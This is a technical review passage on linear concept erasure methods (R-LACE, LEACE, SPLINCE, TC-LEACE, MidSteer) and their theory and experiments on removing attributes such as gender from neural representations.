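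The two theorems assume different kinds of guarding, so they don't show that binary classifiers are safe and multiclass ones are not. The corner classifier leaks with only two classes under ordinary log-linear guardedness, while an evenly split concept cannot leak through any number of classes under exact guarding against discretized models. The number of classes does matter between these cases, when linear rules predict the concept slightly better than chance. Suppose the concept is the sign of the product of 101 independent coordinates, each 1 or −1 with equal probability. No linear rule is right more than 54% of the time, so no binary linear classifier can leak much, but a softmax with 102 classes, one for each possible number of positive coordinates, reveals the concept completely.

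### From log loss to accuracy

Ravfogel and colleagues also define guardedness in terms of accuracy. Under this definition, h ε-guards the representations if the most accurate member of V beats the best constant guess by less than ε. They motivate it with a classifier that always gives the correct label a probability slightly above ½. Its accuracy is perfect, but its log loss is barely better than that of a coin flip. An unrestricted logistic regression could lower this loss by scaling up its weights, which would make it more confident. The four clusters are a stronger example, because even the best log-linear model gains nothing in log loss while a linear rule reaches 75% accuracy.

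The accuracy-based definition gives a direct bound on one kind of unfairness. The independence gap compares how often a classifier predicts each label for the two concept groups:

gap = Σ_y | P(Ŷ = y | group 1) − P(Ŷ = y | group 2) |

Proposition 4.4 states that if the two groups are equally large and the representations are ε-guarded in terms of accuracy, the gap of any binary linear classifier is at most 4ε. The proof uses the classifier's predictions to guess the group. If the share predicted to be "surgeon" is higher by d in group 1 than in group 2, then guessing group 1 whenever the prediction is "surgeon", and group 2 otherwise, is right with probability ½ + d/2. Guardedness keeps d/2 below ε. The gap adds the differences for both labels, which are equal, so it is 2d and therefore below 4ε. The corner classifier reaches the limit because it selects half of one group and none of the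 other, which gives a gap of 1 and an advantage over chance of 0.25.

*LEACE* proves that every linear predictor satisfies statistical parity after successful linear erasure, but only for average scores. The score x₁ + x₂ − 1 averages −1 in both groups, yet the decisions based on it are as unequal as Proposition 4.4 allows. Parity in average scores therefore doesn't ensure equal treatment when a classifier is used to accept or reject people.

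Proposition 4.4 holds no matter how unevenly the groups are distributed across the task's classes, for example if most nurses are women and most surgeons are men. It does not limit the true-positive-rate gap, because the concept can remain readable within one occupation, as the INLP paper noted. In the four clusters, if a vector is known to lie in the upper half, the sign of x₁ is enough to identify the concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this conditional leakage and reports that it persisted after LEACE in the image embeddings of all four general-purpose vision models tested on photographs of celebrities.

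### Leakage in the biographies

In their 2023 experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues tested the theory on the *Bias in Bios* biographies, using R-LACE to erase gender from BERT vectors reduced to 256 dimensions. New log-linear classifiers then predicted gender with an accuracy at most two percentage points above that of always guessing the majority class. Because R-LACE guards against ordinary log-linear models and Theorem 3.2 concerns discretized ones, the researchers applied the rounding after training and repeated the measurements for a range of δ.

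For the binary case they sampled 15 pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse or journalist and surgeon, and compared three quantities:

- the information about gender in the original vectors, before erasure;
- the information in the predictions of an ordinary classifier, which they trained on the guarded vectors to tell the two professions apart;
- the information in the output of an adversarial classifier, which they trained together with a second classifier for the sole purpose of recovering gender.

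The original vectors contained a lot of information about gender at some values of δ. The adversarial classifiers recovered some of it, and the ordinary profession classifiers leaked much less. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute the adversarial leakage to R-LACE generalizing imperfectly to new data. Another possible cause, illustrated by the corner classifier, is that a binary classifier can leak even when the vectors are perfectly guarded against ordinary log-linear models. Their check with new log-linear classifiers might not reveal this, because training on log loss does not search for the most accurate rule. On the four clusters, it would produce weights of zero.

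In the multiclass experiment, they trained the same kind of adversarial pair with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 classes in the first classifier. Between four and eight classes were enough to recover gender almost perfectly. The hyperplane condition of Theorem 3.4 therefore matters in practice for BERT, since a few regions can separate women's biographies from men's after a projection that leaves linear classifiers close to chance.

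These classifiers had gender labels during training and did not predict professions. Their success proves that leaking multiclass classifiers exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. Someone who has gender labels and wants to recover gender could train a small neural network directly on the guarded vectors. The greater worry for fairness is a profession classifier that unintentionally comes to rely on gender. The paper measured leakage from profession classifiers only for pairs of professions, where it was low.

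A classifier for all 28 occupations has more than enough classes to leak gender in this way. That could help explain why the true-positive-rate gap shrank by only a quarter after R-LACE, but the experiments do not test this explanation. Measuring how much gender information the predicted occupations contain would not show whether it is right, because even perfect predictions would reveal something about gender. Goldberg and colleagues call guessing a concept from the task label alone "imputation", and they exclude it by measuring leakage among people with the same label.

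## LEACE and later linear methods (2023 to 2026)

R-LACE searches for its projection by gradient steps, and no theorem guarantees that it finds the right one. *LEACE* (2023), by Nora Belrose, David Schneider-Joseph, Ravfogel, Cotterell, Edward Raff and Stella Biderman, replaced the search with a formula.

The paper first extends guardedness from log loss to any chosen class of loss functions. Guardedness then requires that no allowed predictor beat the best constant guess on any loss in the class. Linear guardedness covers all predictors of the form b + Wx and all non-negative losses that are convex in the prediction, including log loss, squared error and the hinge loss used in support vector machines. For log loss alone, the definition matches the earlier one when ε-guardedness holds for every ε above zero.

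### Equal class means

A representation linearly guards a concept exactly when all classes have the same mean vector. One direction of the proof takes four steps:

1. Take any linear predictor b + Wx and any class. The loss is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average loss over the class is at least the loss at the class's average prediction.
2. The predictor is linear, so the average prediction is the prediction at the class mean.
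3. If every class has the same mean μ, the average prediction is b + Wμ in all of them. The predictor's total loss is then at least that of a constant predictor that always outputs b + Wμ.
4. The best constant predictor does at least as well as this one, so no linear predictor can beat it.

For the converse, suppose the label Z is 0 or 1, and logistic regression does best by ignoring X and always predicting p, the share of class 1. At this optimum, the slope of the average loss with respect to the weights is zero. The slope is the average of (p − Z)X, which equals −Cov(X, Z), so every coordinate of X has zero covariance with Z. This covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference between the class means, so the means are equal. The authors prove the same for any number of classes.

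The theorem shows that R-LACE's relaxation was unnecessary for the guarantee. On centred data with two classes, Xᵀy in the 2022 regression formula points along the difference between the class means. Deleting this direction makes the means equal, so neither linear nor logistic regression can predict the class from the data used to compute it. No other single direction has this effect when deleted, so an exact solution to the R-LACE game with k = 1 must be the projection that removes this one.

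Haghighatkhah and colleagues had already proposed deleting this direction in 2022, calling the method mean projection. Spectral attribute removal (SAL), by Shao, Ziser and Cohen, deletes the leading directions of the covariance between representation and concept, which is equivalent to mean projection when the concept is binary. *LEACE* supplied the missing proof that both methods achieve linear guardedness, provided that SAL deletes every direction with nonzero covariance.

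### The smallest edit

Mean projection and SAL are orthogonal projections, which usually change the data more than necessary. Among all affine maps (a linear map plus a constant) that leave zero covariance with the concept, LEACE has the smallest average squared distance from the original vectors:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean, W is the inverse square root of the covariance matrix of the representations, and W⁺ reverses W. The formula works as follows:

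1. Subtract the mean and multiply by W. This "whitens" the data, so that every direction has variance 1 and the coordinates are uncorrelated.
2. Apply P, the orthogonal projection onto the whitened directions that covary with the concept.
3. Undo the whitening and subtract the result from x.

Suppose a two-dimensional representation has mean zero and covariance matrix [[2, 1], [1, 1]], and the concept has covariance 1 with x₁ and 0 with x₂. The whitening matrix is [[2, −1], [−1, 3]]/√5, which turns the covariance vector (1, 0) into (2, −1)/√5. The component of the whitened data along this vector is x₁ − x₂. Undoing the whitening gives (x₁ − x₂, 0), and subtracting that from x leaves (x₂, x₂). The average squared change is 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. Orthogonal projection would give (0, x₂), with an average squared change of 2.

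If y and n each have variance 1, the pair (y + n, n) from the regression example has this covariance matrix. LEACE turns the pair into (n, n), removing only y, while orthogonal projection also removes n from the first coordinate. A newly fitted linear classifier without regularization would do equally well on either result. LEACE's smaller edit helps when the next part of the network is already trained and uses the n in the first coordinate.

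LEACE leaves the four clusters of the previous section unchanged, because the two concept classes already have equal means. A linear rule can still beat chance on them, because accuracy is not a convex loss.

If the concept label of every example is known, Oracle LEACE can make an even smaller edit. It subtracts the part of each representation that a linear regression can predict from the label. With two equally common classes, this moves each class halfway towards the other's mean. EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, warns that the edit can make the concept easier for nonlinear models to extract. In its preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on the edited data often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data.

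For example, if a feature takes only whole numbers and the class means are 0.6 apart, oracle LEACE adds 0.3 to one class and subtracts 0.3 from the other, so the fractional part identifies the class. Ordinary LEACE avoids this by applying the same map to every example.

### Tests on biographies

"LEACE: Perfect Linear Concept Erasure in Closed Form" compared LEACE, R-LACE and INLP on the *Bias in Bios* biographies, using a frozen BERT. LEACE brought gender prediction down to chance by removing one dimension. R-LACE came close with a small edit, but INLP did not. LEACE was also about 100 times faster than R-LACE.

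Erasure lowered profession-prediction accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and the true-positive-rate gap from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392. However, refitting the profession classifier on the edited vectors raised its accuracy to 78.1% and the gap to 0.158. The paper describes the setup ambiguously, but the contrast with refitting implies that the gap of 0.084 came from a classifier trained before erasure.

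These gaps are not directly comparable with those in the R-LACE paper, where the initial gap was 0.145. With refitted classifiers, though, the relative reductions were similar, at a fifth for LEACE and a quarter for R-LACE.

### What language models rely on

Amnesic probing, which tests what a model relies on by erasing information, is more informative with LEACE because its edits are smaller. The LEACE paper reports an experiment that erased information about 18 part-of-speech tags from one layer of BERT at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds and still left the tags partly predictable, whereas LEACE removed only 17. Seventeen are enough because the 18 class means' deviations from the overall mean, weighted by class size, sum to zero. With LEACE, word prediction suffered little until layer 8 and most at layer 11. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, but it removed so many dimensions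 that the damage is hard to attribute to the loss of part-of-speech information.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated more of the original study, including its controls with random deletions. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy, with the control in brackets. Accuracy was 94.12% before any edit.

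| Erased property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency labels | 8.74% (4.67%) | 79.49% (93.98%) | 86.82% (93.71%) |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 14.60% (4.86%) | 65.39% (93.85%) | 70.96% (94.01%) |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 72.95% (90.21%) | 86.87% (94.05%) | 90.18% (93.95%) |

For the first two properties, INLP did less damage than random deletion, so its results don't show whether BERT relies on those properties. Mean projection and LEACE passed the control in all three cases. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues added the correct labels back after erasure, accuracy rose to about 97% for both methods, which suggests that the missing labels had caused most of the drop. They recommend trying mean projection first because it is simpler. But accuracy was higher after LEACE for every property, so mean projection probably removed some other useful information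 too.

LEACE also made it practical to erase a concept at every layer, a procedure called concept scrubbing. Because editing one layer changes the inputs to all later ones, concept scrubbing fits an erasure to the first layer, passes the edited vectors to the second, fits a new erasure there, and so on. Early attempts sometimes failed because LEACE, unlike an orthogonal projection, can lengthen vectors, and at some layers their lengths grew uncontrollably. Where LEACE would increase the total variance, the procedure therefore uses a mixture of the LEACE and SAL matrices, in the proportion that restores the original variance. Any such mixture still guards the concept, because both matrices map the covariance between the vectors and the concept to zero.

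They erased part-of-speech information from the LLaMA and Pythia families of language models and measured how many bits each model needed per byte of text. Fewer bits mean better predictions.

| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
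| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The LEACE paper concludes that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech and that SAL would have exaggerated this reliance. The LLaMA results support both conclusions. However, three of the four Pythia models did worse after LEACE than a predictor that uses only how common each token is. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should do better than that, so LEACE probably damaged those three in other ways.

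### Concepts that correlate with the task

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that INLP can fail when the concept correlates with the task, even if the two occupy separate coordinates and the concept's coordinates predict the concept perfectly. For example, the task might be to predict profession and the concept might be gender. If profession matches gender among the few people closest to the boundary between women and men, INLP's classifier can widen the gap between the two groups by giving profession some weight.

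Deleting the gender classifier's weight vector then mixes gender into the profession coordinate, so a profession classifier that did not depend on gender can start to do so. Later rounds of INLP cannot undo the mixing, and enough of them can destroy the whole representation. In experiments on four datasets, INLP removed more task information as the correlation between the concept and the task label grew, until the task classifier was no more accurate than random guessing.

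*LEACE* cites this collateral damage as the reason INLP cannot run at every layer. LEACE trains no classifier, so a few people near a border cannot determine the direction it erases. It still has to deal with the correlation between profession and gender. Suppose each is coded as 1 or −1 and the two agree for 75% of people. Deleting the gender coordinate would leave profession, which alone predicts gender with 75% accuracy. LEACE therefore also subtracts half the gender value from the profession value. This gives both genders the same mean but mixes gender into the profession coordinate.

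Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, introduce SPLINCE, which removes all covariance with the concept and adds a second constraint that the covariance vector with the task must stay exactly the same. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) distinguishes this from the weaker requirement of preserving only the vector's length. In the example, LEACE lowers the covariance between the profession coordinate and profession from 1 to 0.75, while SPLINCE keeps it at 1.

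For a binary concept, SPLINCE and LEACE delete the same direction and differ only in where they place the remaining data. Holstege and colleagues show that a linear classifier retrained without regularization makes the same predictions after either method. SPLINCE can therefore improve on LEACE only when the linear classifier is regularized or is not retrained.

He and colleagues (November 2026) proved that no method can fully avoid this conflict. If women and men have the same mean within each profession, each gender's overall mean is an average of the profession means, weighted by the share of that gender in each profession. These weights differ between women and men, so with two professions the overall means can match only if both professions have the same mean, which would remove the linear information about profession. A method that equalizes the overall means and keeps this information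 must therefore leave a gender difference within at least one profession.

They propose equalizing the means within each task group instead. Their method, TC-LEACE, applies the LEACE formula to the covariance between representation and concept within each group. The table shows the three formulas applied to the example.

| Profession, gender | Share of people | LEACE | SPLINCE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
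| (1, 1) | 37.5% | (0.5, 0) | (0.67, 0.33) | (1, 0.5) |
| (1, −1) | 12.5% | (1.5, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, 0.5) |
| (−1, 1) | 12.5% | (−1.5, 0) | (−2, −1) | (−1, −0.5) |
| (−1, −1) | 37.5% | (−0.5, 0) | (−0.67, −0.33) | (−1, −0.5) |

After LEACE or SPLINCE, anyone who knows a person's profession can still recover that person's gender from the representation. TC-LEACE hides gender within each profession, but the representation is not linearly guarded overall because profession still predicts gender.

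He and colleagues tested the methods on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung. The researchers measured the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

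After LEACE, a linear classifier for tubes scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the erasure. But an attacker who knew the diagnosis and could use a neural network still scored 0.771 on new images within diagnosis groups, compared with 0.870 before erasure. The attacker scored almost the same after TC-LEACE, 0.767, because that method also guards only against linear models. TC-LEACE did preserve the task better. Linear detection of collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.865, compared with 0.731 after LEACE.

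The guarantee also weakens on unseen data, because the class means in a new sample differ slightly from those used to fit the erasure. On celebrity photographs, linear attackers that were not given the task label scored between 0.538 and 0.554 after LEACE. TC-LEACE's advantage on the task appeared mainly where task and concept were strongly associated. Across all 85 attribute pairs, the advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

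### From erasure to steering and text

Developers often control a generative model by steering, which means changing its internal representations while it produces text or images. A common steering vector is the difference between the mean representations with and without a concept. Adding this vector to every representation shifts them all equally, so it doesn't erase the concept. A variant used for erasure instead subtracts each representation's component along the vector. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that this variant is identical to LEACE if the representations have mean zero and variance 1 in every direction, because LEACE's whitening step then changes nothing. On other data, the variant generally makes a larger edit than LEACE.

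They also extend the formula from erasing a concept to replacing it. Doubling what LEACE subtracts reverses the concept's covariance, which swaps the two classes and so also changes representations that already had the desired concept. MidSteer instead finds the smallest affine edit that gives the edited representations the same covariance with the source concept as the original ones had with the target concept.

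In a test on the image generator SDXL, the swap and MidSteer turned horses into motorcycles about equally well. When the prompt already asked for a motorcycle, the swap lowered the image's motorcycle score from 70.7 to 53.3, while MidSteer left it at 70.7. On Llama-2-7B-chat, MidSteer lowered a toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 without reducing measured helpfulness. The Llama test applied MidSteer at five times the strength given in the theorem, so the proof that MidSteer makes the smallest edit does not apply to that result.

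*Intervention Lens* (Avitan, Cotterell, Goldberg and Ravfogel, 2024) examines how such erasure edits would change a text's wording. The method encodes a biography as a vector, edits the vector, and uses a trained inversion model to write a text whose vector matches the edited one. The model drafts a text, encodes it, compares its vector with the edited one, and revises the draft, repeating these steps.

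LEACE rarely produced gender-neutral biographies. Human readers had judged 85% of the women's original biographies to be about women and 11% to be about men. After erasure, the figures were 26% and 66%. Standard English biographies use gendered pronouns, so the inversion model probably had to pick one even when the vector held little information about which to use. Erasure also made "babies", "classrooms" and "compassion" less common in the women's biographies, and "authority" and "adventure" more common. The vectors therefore encoded gender through more than names and pronouns, although imperfect inversion may explain some of the changes.

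Avitan and colleagues then added the rewritten biographies to the training data of a profession classifier. The LEACE versions reduced the true-positive-rate gap from 14.27 to 12.95 percentage points and raised accuracy from 86.42% to 86.59%. Removing pronouns and other explicit gender markers from the original texts reduced the gap more, to 11.22 points, but lowered accuracy to 85.33%. Only MiMiC+, which pushes each vector strongly towards the other gender, produced a smaller gap, 10.59 points, with 85.76% accuracy.
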